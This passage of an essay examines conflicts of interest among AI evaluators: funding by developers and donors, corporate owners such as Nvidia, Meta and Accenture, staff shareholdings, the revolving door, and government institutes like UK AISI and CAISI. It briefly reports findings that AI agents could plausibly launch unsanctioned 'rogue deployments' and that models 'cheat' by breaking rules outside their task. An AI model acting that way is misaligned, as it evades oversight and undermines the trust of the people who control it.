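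*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides some direct evidence on reputation from Gujarat. It measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms at plants that chose their own auditors. Fifteen of the firms reported less pollution on average than the engineers found, though for eight of them the difference could have been chance. The firms ranged from three that understated pollution by at least half a standard deviation to some with no detectable bias. Most plants wanted a flattering report, so it is puzzling that accurate auditors found any customers.

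Relatively clean plants seem to have hired more accurate auditors to impress the regulator, whose head said it could tell good auditors from bad ones. Auditors three-quarters of the way up the accuracy ranking charged 12 per cent more than those a quarter of the way up, and the plants they audited received 22 per cent fewer costly penalties. With only 17 audit firms, the difference in fees could be due to chance, but the difference in penalties was statistically significant. More accurate auditors also seemed to earn more from consulting, the opposite of what one would expect from the Enron story.

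A good reputation had some value in Gujarat, but it didn't stop most auditors from under-reporting. It let a few accurate firms survive alongside many inaccurate ones because the regulator could tell them apart. Similarly, a careful AI developer might hire a strict auditor to distinguish itself from its rivals, while a careless one might hire a lenient auditor. This would help regulators or customers only if they knew which auditors were strict, and AI auditors have so far had little time to build a record that anyone could check.

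### Who pays AI auditors

AI evaluators in 2026 receive donations, fees, free use of models, or a combination of these. METR has gone furthest in avoiding developers' money. It accepts none for its risk assessments and depends mainly on donors. In a funding update of 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, for work including risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. With that much funding, losing a developer's goodwill would hurt METR less than it would hurt a small firm that needs a contract to pay next month's salaries.

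METR still receives free use of developers' models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluator that accepts API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models, from six firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Whether credits count as payment depends on how the evaluator uses them. If it uses them only to test the model it is auditing, they resemble the ledgers a company lends to its accountant, and the evaluator gains nothing from them. If it also uses them for research it would otherwise have to pay for, they work like income, which the developer could withdraw. METR uses its free access for its own research too, so some of that access works like income.

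OpenAI's programme of outside testing uses both payments and credits. In a reply published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company wrote that it had paid private consultants in some instances, and that "payment is not conditioned on the content of their findings". Under this policy a favourable report does not earn a larger fee, but OpenAI can still decide whether to hire the same consultants again. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists building trust in the company's own evaluations and safeguards as one aim of inviting outside experts. That aim gives the company a reason to prefer testers whose reports inspire trust.

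Some evaluators are for-profit companies. Vals AI, for example, tests how well models perform professional work in fields such as law and finance. Such a firm can earn money both from businesses that buy AI and from those that build it, and the two kinds of customer want different things. If a test overrates a bad model, the model's developer gains and a law firm that chooses it loses money. A reader therefore learns more from knowing who an evaluator's largest customers are than from knowing that it is for-profit.

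Goodfire, the interpretability company, shows how an evaluation can become a service for the developer. OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other evaluators in November 2026. Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help with debugging and alignment. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for the work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, comments that this looks a lot like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI is getting the help, and there is nothing improper about it. But it would be a problem if OpenAI or Goodfire later presented the work as an independent judgement on whether OpenAI's training is safe, because Goodfire would be assessing models it had helped to repair.

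Money and access can be hard to separate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who wrote two of the state's laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they were leaving out to keep their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand and she names no evaluator, but it describes the same calculation as the one about future fees.

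### FrontierMath and late disclosure

Hidden funding can damage trust even when nobody proves that it changed a result, as a dispute about a mathematics test shows. In November 2024 Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, published FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new and very difficult problems written for it by mathematicians. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch didn't disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent.

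Some of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to test this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that the organisation had made a mistake. Its agreement with OpenAI had restricted what it could disclose, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the contributors.

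In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. Epoch's test and OpenAI's December test used different sets of problems and different versions of the model, and OpenAI may have allowed the model more computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The episode gives some reason to trust Epoch, because it published a result unwelcome to a company that had funded it.

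FrontierMath measures a model's ability rather than its safety, and Epoch was not auditing OpenAI. But people relied on the December score partly because they thought an outsider had made the test. They would have read it more cautiously if they had known that the company announcing the score had commissioned the problems and held most of the answers. Epoch may have been independent in fact throughout, but for six weeks it appeared to have fewer ties to OpenAI than it did. A funder can cause this problem by insisting on secrecy, without asking for any change to the work.

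### Dependence on donors

Evaluators who refuse developers' money usually need donors instead. Unlike a developer, a donor normally gains or loses nothing when a particular model passes a test. But a donor who fears a catastrophe can still make an evaluator too harsh, and the experiment on investor-paid ratings suggests that people lean towards the interests of whoever pays them.

METR's reports to its donors offer a small test of this worry. Its *Progress Report* (2026) includes some alarming findings, such as that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. But METR also wrote that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, and that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term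 power. An evaluator that wrote only to keep its donors frightened would probably have left those statements out. The report does read somewhat like an advertisement, though, because it calls METR's study the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind to date.

In Gujarat too, outside funders paid the auditors, through a central pool for which the researchers had raised the money. Those funders were paying for accurate readings, and the researchers used surprise checks to see whether they were getting them. A donor to an AI evaluator rarely has such a check. She can see whether a report attracted attention or influenced a law, but she can't easily see whether it was right, so she may reward evaluators for attention instead of accuracy. To avoid this, donors could pay a second team to repeat a sample of the evaluator's tests.

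Donations can also stop. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for a large system of independent assessment, and they note that many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess. An evaluator that hires many researchers when donations are high still has to pay them when donations fall, and developers are the obvious source of money. The evaluator whose views MINT Research records was most confident about the need to settle the question of developer funding in advance. He thought an explicit policy, such as a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors, would be better than gradually accepting developers' money and weak standards.

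## Corporate owners, investors and personal stakes

An auditor that takes no fee from a developer may still belong to a company that does business with the developer, and its staff may own the developer's shares. The table lists four such ties, with an example of how each could weaken an audit at each stage.

| Tie | What the auditor examines | What she concludes | What she publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
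| A parent company owns the auditor | The developer withholds secrets that the parent could use | She trusts the parent's customers too readily and its rivals too little | The parent's executives delay a report that would embarrass a customer |
| An investor owns shares in both sides | The board favours work that raises the value of both holdings | Probably little changes, since researchers rarely deal with investors | Managers who need more funding avoid a public quarrel |
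| The auditor or its parent has other business with the developer | She leaves out the product her colleagues sell | She accepts a colleague's good opinion of the product | She gives bad news to the developer and not to the public |
| Staff own the developer's shares or want to work there | They avoid tests that would annoy future colleagues | They accept a doubtful explanation | They word a serious criticism mildly |

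The same ties can make an auditor too harsh if its parent company or investors have an interest in a rival of the developer, or if the auditor owns shares in one. The ties in the cases below are mostly well documented, but none of the evidence shows that a tie changed an audit's result.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, Hugging Face's team will join Nvidia, but its site will remain open to models and computing platforms from other suppliers. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face in October about outside evaluation. The talks may not lead to an agreement, so Nvidia's purchase creates only a potential conflict of interest.

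If they succeed, an auditor of Anthropic will have a parent company, Nvidia, with several interests in the result. Nvidia sells chips to Anthropic and said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in the company, so it gains when Anthropic grows. But Nvidia also publishes its own models, more than 500 of them on Hugging Face, which compete with Anthropic's. Nobody can predict which interest would prevail.

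The effect on access is easier to predict. Anthropic uses competing chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's, and would be unlikely to want an Nvidia subsidiary to read its plans for those chips. It already withholds its models' architecture from METR, which has no chipmaker as a parent. Hugging Face might therefore see less than METR does, even if Nvidia never interfered.

Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in ITPro's *Nvidia's Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers* that Hugging Face's value lies in its neutrality. He expects Nvidia to keep the site open to many suppliers because wider use of open models creates demand for its hardware. That is a good reason to expect a neutral website, but it gives much less reason to expect Nvidia to welcome a damning report on one of its large customers.

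The purchase also shows how quickly a check on ownership can go out of date. According to ITPro, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. A developer or reader who checked the company's independence then would have been reassured, but would need to check again now.

### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, had commercial ties to them long before Meta bought a stake in it. In 2023 it announced a service for testing language models, which OpenAI was already using for red-teaming. Scale AI's *Building Trust in AI* described the company as the data partner of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, and presented this as a qualification for testing models. People who prepare training data do learn where models go wrong, but if a model fails because of bad data, a tester that supplied the data has a reason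 to look for another explanation.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, whose work included evaluating the models of Meta's competitors. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale, although OpenAI said it had started doing so before the deal. Press reports emphasised the competitors' fear that Meta would learn about their research, rather than any suspicion that Scale would slant its tests.

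Meta's stake creates a possible conflict of interest whenever Scale compares Meta's models with other companies' models, though it doesn't show that Scale has favoured Meta in any comparison. The competitors' reaction does show that an evaluator can lose access because of a part-owner, even if that owner never gives it instructions. If only its owner trusts it, the evaluator won't have the access it needs to compare the industry's models in any depth.

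### Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire

Goodfire is analysing OpenAI's models during training, and one of its investors is Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. In Goodfire's announcement of a $50 million funding round, Anthropic's Dario Amodei refers to "our investment in Goodfire". IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report that relays The Information's reporting, puts Anthropic's investment at $1 million.

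Anthropic may still hold its shares in Goodfire. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* doesn't name Anthropic among the investors in the next round, which valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, but the list ends with "and others". Even investors who don't take part in a round usually keep their existing shares.

Anthropic's $1 million investment is trivial to Anthropic and was a fiftieth of what Goodfire raised in that first round, so it is unlikely to give Anthropic much influence. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Salesforce Ventures, which invested in Goodfire's second round, have more at stake because they have also invested in Anthropic. Bad news about OpenAI could raise the value of their Anthropic stakes, but venture investors don't normally tell a company's researchers what to conclude.

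OpenAI is probably a stronger influence. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand its security breaches. A sale at $5 billion would have given Goodfire's shareholders $3.75 billion more than the February valuation. If a harsh report on OpenAI reduced the chance of another such offer by one percentage point, it would cost them an expected $37.5 million. Anthropic, as a Goodfire shareholder, would lose a little too.

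The two companies did not reach a deal. TheZvi relays the report that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise, and invites readers to judge the company's motives accordingly. The refusal suggests that its managers weren't simply after a quick sale. But IT之家 adds that they expected to create more value in the long run by selling their technology to several developers. If so, Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with all of them.

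These ties would matter more if OpenAI publicly cited Goodfire's work, which is now mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four, so readers can't yet tell how much such a citation would prove.

### Accenture and Faculty

Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic and owns Faculty, one of Anthropic's evaluators. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty a month later. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it was working on an arrangement for Faculty to evaluate its models, attack them and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic has since said that its partnerships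 with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage and give those evaluators less access than METR has.

The arrangement resembles Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron, except that Accenture earns much of its money alongside the developer rather than from it. If Faculty published evidence that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's consultants would have to explain to their clients why they had recommended it.

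Accenture would also suffer if Claude failed in a client's business, so it has good reason to want Faculty to find Claude's faults. It has less reason to want Faculty to publish them, since it can protect its clients by telling Anthropic privately. The partnership may therefore weaken Faculty's published report more than its investigation. Accenture also works with OpenAI, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic but gives it an interest in keeping customers confident in AI generally.

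### Staff who own shares

Developers pay their staff partly in shares, so many of the people best qualified to audit a developer have a financial interest in it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have both deep expertise and freedom from commercial influence, but an audit firm that excludes everyone with shares to avoid conflicts of interest loses expertise. Asking recruits to sell their shares often doesn't work because, as Koivula and Tlaie explain, they usually can't sell them until a certain period has passed.

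In a hypothetical pool of 100 qualified people, 30 own shares in developer A, another 20 own shares in developer B, and 50 own shares in neither. Excluding all shareholders leaves 50 people. If people are excluded only from auditing a company they own shares in, 70 can audit A and 80 can audit B. But 20 of the 70 who can audit A own shares in its competitor and might profit from a harsh report.

Apollo Research uses the narrower rule, barring anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from working on its evaluation. Its published norms don't mention shares in competitors. This is a reasonable compromise for a small evaluator if someone without shares in any developer checks the conclusions.

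The size of a stake also matters. An engineer with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $20,000 if her report reduced their value by 1 per cent. A colleague with no shares may have more to lose if she hopes to work for the developer. If the job paid $500,000 a year more than her current one and she expected to stay for three years, a harsh report that cut her chance of an offer by 10 percentage points would cost her an expected $150,000.

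Embedded evaluators are especially well placed to get a job at the developer they evaluate. Six METR employees have Anthropic's hardware and office space, and six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will get to know the people who make hiring decisions, who will see their work every day.

### Whose conflicts, and who hears about them

METR's conflict-of-interest policy is meant to protect readers, who can take into account the conflicts METR discloses in each assessment. METR also bans donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including gifts made "at the direction of" such employees. Without that wording, a wealthy employee could give through a charitable fund that follows her advice.

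The ban mentions employees, but wealthy people can have a stake in a developer without working for it. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought it donations. The fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The conflict is remote, because Tallinn has given money to reduce the risks of AI for many years and METR has many other supporters, but readers of METR's reports on Anthropic would still want to know about it.

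Apollo has a different rule about investors. Apart from payment under its contracts with them, it accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Under that rule, Goodfire could not have taken Anthropic's money and then evaluated Anthropic, but it could have evaluated OpenAI. The rule also does not cover investment from a venture fund that owns shares in a developer. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Such a company can sell shares to investors, so these gaps in the rule are now more relevant.

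OpenAI also screens its assessors, but for different reasons. Mother Jones reports that in many cases the company approves each member of the research team. OpenAI says it drew up its procedures with the assessors' help, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. It has a legitimate interest in knowing whether an assessor is married to an engineer at Google or owns shares in Anthropic. It has much less reason to worry about an assessor who owns shares in OpenAI, although that is the conflict the public would most want to know about. A declaration of interests made only to OpenAI would therefore protect the company more than it would protect readers, so readers need to see it too.

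The Mother Jones article ends with a disclosure that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Readers can judge whether the lawsuit influenced the criticism and check the quoted terms against the assessors' own announcements.

### When auditors join their clients

Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated. They write that research on financial auditing shows such incentives "systematically bias findings" in managers' favour, but the findings of studies on auditors who join companies they audited are more mixed.

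Two studies suggest that auditors are lenient toward companies whose executives or directors have links to the audit firm. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director had larger abnormal accruals than other companies. Abnormal accruals are the part of reported profit that neither cash payments nor a statistical model of the business can explain, and they may be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures. *Audit Quality and Executive Officers' Affiliations with CPA Firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies received clean audit opinions significantly more often when their executives had links to the audit firm, such as having worked there.

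*The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) compared companies that hired a financial executive directly from their auditor with companies that hired from elsewhere or made no such appointment. The companies that hired from their auditor did not appear to manipulate their profits more than the others.

All three studies are hard to interpret because companies choose whom to hire. A company's complicated accounts may explain both why it needs a former auditor and why its accruals are unusual. Clean opinions might also be deserved if an executive who used to be an auditor keeps better books. The studies mostly cover audits after the move, when the auditor is dealing with a former colleague, so they provide little evidence about whether that colleague was lenient with the company while hoping for the job.

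Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before they moved, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of other companies. The prospect of the job is a likelier explanation than general leniency, which would have raised their other ratings too.

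Kempf (2020) found in *The Job Rating Game* that analysts who left for investment banks had on average been more accurate than colleagues rating similar securities. The two results are compatible, since someone who wants to impress employers has a reason to do good work in general and to favor one company in particular. An AI evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer might likewise evaluate other companies well but be too lenient with that developer.

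Nobody has enough data to repeat these studies on AI auditors, but people already move in both directions between AI developers and auditors. Nick Cammarata used to work at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that his work particularly interested Altman during the companies' talks. His history gives Goodfire useful knowledge of OpenAI. It would create a conflict of interest only if he worked on an assessment of OpenAI and still had friends or shares there that affected his judgement.

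Mikita Balesni went the other way, from Apollo to OpenAI. According to TheZvi, OpenAI later dismissed him and two other safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. Balesni says that in his last week he saw external auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked his colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Balesni may have a grievance over his dismissal, and Apollo is one of the assessors that would benefit from better access. Still, his account suggests that an evaluator who joins a developer can keep arguing for outside scrutiny.

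In the study of rating analysts, the leniency appeared before the analysts left. This suggests that an evaluator should tell her employer as soon as she starts discussing a job with a developer, and stop working on that developer's audit the same day. A cooling-off period that began when she resigned would make the job less tempting, but it could not correct a report she had already written.

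## State-run and state-dependent auditors

A government body can audit a developer without charging it a fee, selling it advice or hoping for another contract. Taxes pay its employees, so they lose no income by writing a harsh report. The state can give its auditor powers that no private firm has, such as a right to demand documents or enter a building. Governments also have information that private testers lack. For example, whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon depends partly on which steps amateurs still fail at, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret.

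La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, describes how the American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. A carmaker can't stop these tests by refusing to cooperate, because anyone can buy a car, but an unreleased AI model is much harder to obtain. Developers do give governments unusual access when they choose to. In May 2026, CAISI said that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that its agreements allowed tests in classified settings.

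### Four types of auditor

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, to determine which parts of an AI audit a government should carry out itself. The table summarises the four types of auditor the paper describes.

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
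| Public body | Faces public scrutiny | Inflexible | Built up if the public cares about the risk | Security clearances and legal mandates |
| Private auditor appointed by a public body | Must do good work to be chosen again | Inflexible, because of public tendering | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
| Private auditor chosen by the developer | Has a reason to be lenient in order to be chosen again | Flexible | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
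| The developer's own auditors | Serve private interests | Directly available | Know the product | Internal |

The same private firm could appear in either of the middle rows, depending on who appoints it. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had.

Stein and colleagues would choose who does an audit based on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to check the developer's claims. When these are high, they favour a public body or an auditor it appoints, because independence matters most. When these are low, efficiency matters more, and whoever already has the staff can do the work. For advanced AI, they want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight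 could audit governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's answers.

They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this, and propose paying them with a mix of public money and industry fees. These fees needn't create the problems of the developer-pays model if the law sets the amount and a developer can't withhold payment after a bad report.

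Stein and colleagues' case studies describe who audits each industry but don't measure how well the audits work. Public bodies are more involved where the risks are severe, which might be because they do the job better or because frightened voters demand it. Stein and colleagues also warn that their ratings are idealised and that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting. The high rating for public bodies depends on public scrutiny, so it should fall if the public can't see those bodies' findings.

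### The state's own interests

A government often promotes the industry that its auditor examines. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI testing unit CAISI in June 2025 and told it to test models, serve as the industry's main contact in government, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Evidence that an American model was dangerous would make guarding against such regulation harder, because foreign regulators could cite that evidence. CAISI also assesses the systems of America's adversaries, where a bad result does not create the same conflict.

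Governments also buy AI, so a ministry, like Accenture, may want a model's faults found but not published. Disputes over a purchase can also make a government hostile to the developer. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic.

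CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so one of Anthropic's evaluators belonged to a department that was restricting Anthropic's business. There is no evidence that CAISI changed a finding as a result. But if CAISI had published a damning assessment of Claude that month, readers could reasonably have wondered whether the dispute had influenced the assessment.

A government that owned shares in a developer would gain from its success like any other shareholder, and could also decide which of the developer's rivals received contracts and export licences. Even without shares, a government controls a public auditor's budget, leadership and instructions. If the auditor offends the government, it has no other clients to rely on, as a private auditor might.

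### Separating Chinese audit firms from the state

China provides some evidence that state sponsors can make auditors more lenient. In the mid-1990s most Chinese audit firms belonged to or depended on government bodies, such as local finance bureaus. Many of the listed companies they audited were also state-controlled, so the same local government might have an interest in both the auditor and the client. In the late 1990s the central government ordered audit firms to cut their ties with these sponsors.

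Two studies found that after the separation, auditors were more likely to issue critical opinions, meaning opinions that stop short of a clean pass. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2001), in *Auditor-Government Associations and Auditor Independence in China*, and Gul, Sami and Zhou (2009), in *Auditor Disaffiliation Program in China and Auditor Independence*, both interpreted the change as a gain in independence.

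The separation also made audit firms more dependent on their clients, because they now had to find business without a sponsor's help. That should have made them more reluctant to criticise. If critical opinions became more common anyway, either the sponsors had seriously restrained auditors from criticising or something else was making them more critical.

Several changes could explain why auditors criticised accounts more often. New national auditing standards took effect in 1996, and regulators became stricter after a series of accounting scandals. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 may have made companies' accounts worse, giving auditors more to criticise. Accountants who now owned their firms also had more of their own money to lose in a lawsuit, which could have made them more careful, or quicker to criticise sound accounts to protect themselves.

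A comparison with firms that never had a sponsor would help separate the effect of losing a sponsor from the effects of the crisis and the new standards. In an invented example, critical opinions rise from 10 to 18 per cent of reports at firms that lost their sponsors, and from 10 to 15 per cent at firms that were always private. Both groups faced the same crisis and new standards, so losing a sponsor could account for only 3 of the 8 percentage points. The comparison would not establish whether the extra criticism was correct.

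The Chinese case is an imperfect parallel to AI auditing because the American and British governments don't own the developers that their institutes test. The parallel would be closer if either government bought a large stake in one of these developers.

### Boeing's employees and the aviation regulator

A public auditor may also have to rely on the company it audits. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of airliner, but it has too few engineers to check every part of a design. The law therefore allows it to delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees checked and approved parts of the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

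Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee's final report on the crashes, published in September 2020, criticised both the FAA's oversight and the conflicts of interest in the delegation system, under which Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

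The failure had causes besides delegation. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's own staff about MCAS, so a regulator that delegated nothing could have been misled too. Air travel had also become much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. Delegation saved the agency from duplicating Boeing's expertise but made it harder for the agency to notice when Boeing's experts gave it wrong answers.

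Stein and colleagues class aviation among the industries where public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. This classification describes who has the authority, but Boeing's own employees did some of the judging of the company. An AI institute could end up in a similar position if it had too few staff to run its own tests and had to review the developer's summaries instead.

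### The British and American institutes

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can force a developer to hand over a model. The table compares them in late 2026.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no power to compel access | Part of the Commerce Department, with no permanent legal standing |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Mandate | Assess and help to manage the risks of advanced AI | Test AI for risks to national security, and represent American interests |
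| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Publication | Publishes research on the risks it finds | Stopped publishing after White House officials intervened |

The budgets come from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article that calls UK AISI the best-funded agency of its kind. CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people at a full cost of $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. That is far fewer than the hundreds of employees Stein and colleagues have in mind. A small institute can still do good work, as the team that attacked ChatGPT Agent did in 2025, but it must limit itself to a few questions.

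### UK AISI and its dependence on access

UK AISI's record is the better argument for public auditors. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. It has also attracted skilled staff despite paying less than the private sector.

Some of the institute's published findings are unwelcome to developers. In 2026 it reported on models that "cheat" by acting outside their task or breaking rules they have been given. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the research suggests that as models become more capable, their cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging, particularly in cybersecurity. But a finding about models in general is easier to publish than one that names a company about to release a product, so this is only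 modest evidence of how the institute would behave in a confrontation.

UK AISI takes no fees from developers, but their goodwill still matters to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe its operating model as "under threat" because it depends on seeing models before release and has no legal power to require this. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out that Britain still has no comprehensive AI law that could give the institute that power.

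The institute also depends on a foreign government. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. That month UK AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

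Britain's only major AI developer, London-based Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. The British government therefore has less reason than Washington to protect a national champion, but also less power over the companies it wants to test. A developer or the White House might be able to end the institute's access if offended, and British ministers have other reasons to stay on good terms with both.

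UK AISI is close to its own government too. In September 2026 its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The second post lets her take the institute's findings to people who can act on them. But it would lead to self-review if the institute later had to judge a safeguard she had recommended. The institute is also part of a government department and has no separate legal status, so ministers could tell it to withhold a report.

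### CAISI and the White House

Government interference has already happened at CAISI. CAISI seemed to be growing in spring 2026, and by early May it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's plan for AI, so a politician had helped to set the terms on which developers and evaluators worked together.

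The government had already removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job in April. Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take it. Tom's Hardware relays a report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. It is reasonable to worry about a former employee evaluating his old company, but the usual remedy is to assign that company's models to somebody else. Dismissing him also showed his successors that a connection with a company the White House disliked could end their careers at CAISI. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the department gave no reason.

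*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that CAISI stopped publishing model assessments after officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to halt them while the government implemented a new executive order. White House officials also had CAISI take down an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

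The order invited developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework for these tests. But it did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI had not resumed publishing its research by November.

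Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model attacks computer networks could help an attacker. Government officials can act on secret findings, so CAISI may still be a useful auditor for them. But customers and voters learn nothing from an assessment they can't see. Officials could have published the reports with the dangerous details removed, and publishing the framework's general criteria would presumably reveal little sensitive information.

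In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's order that agencies stop saying "artificial intelligence". It still had no permanent director.

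Critics of the move told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since more money would help an auditor find more faults, while closer political control might lead it to report fewer of them. So far, publication has stopped and the extra money has not arrived.

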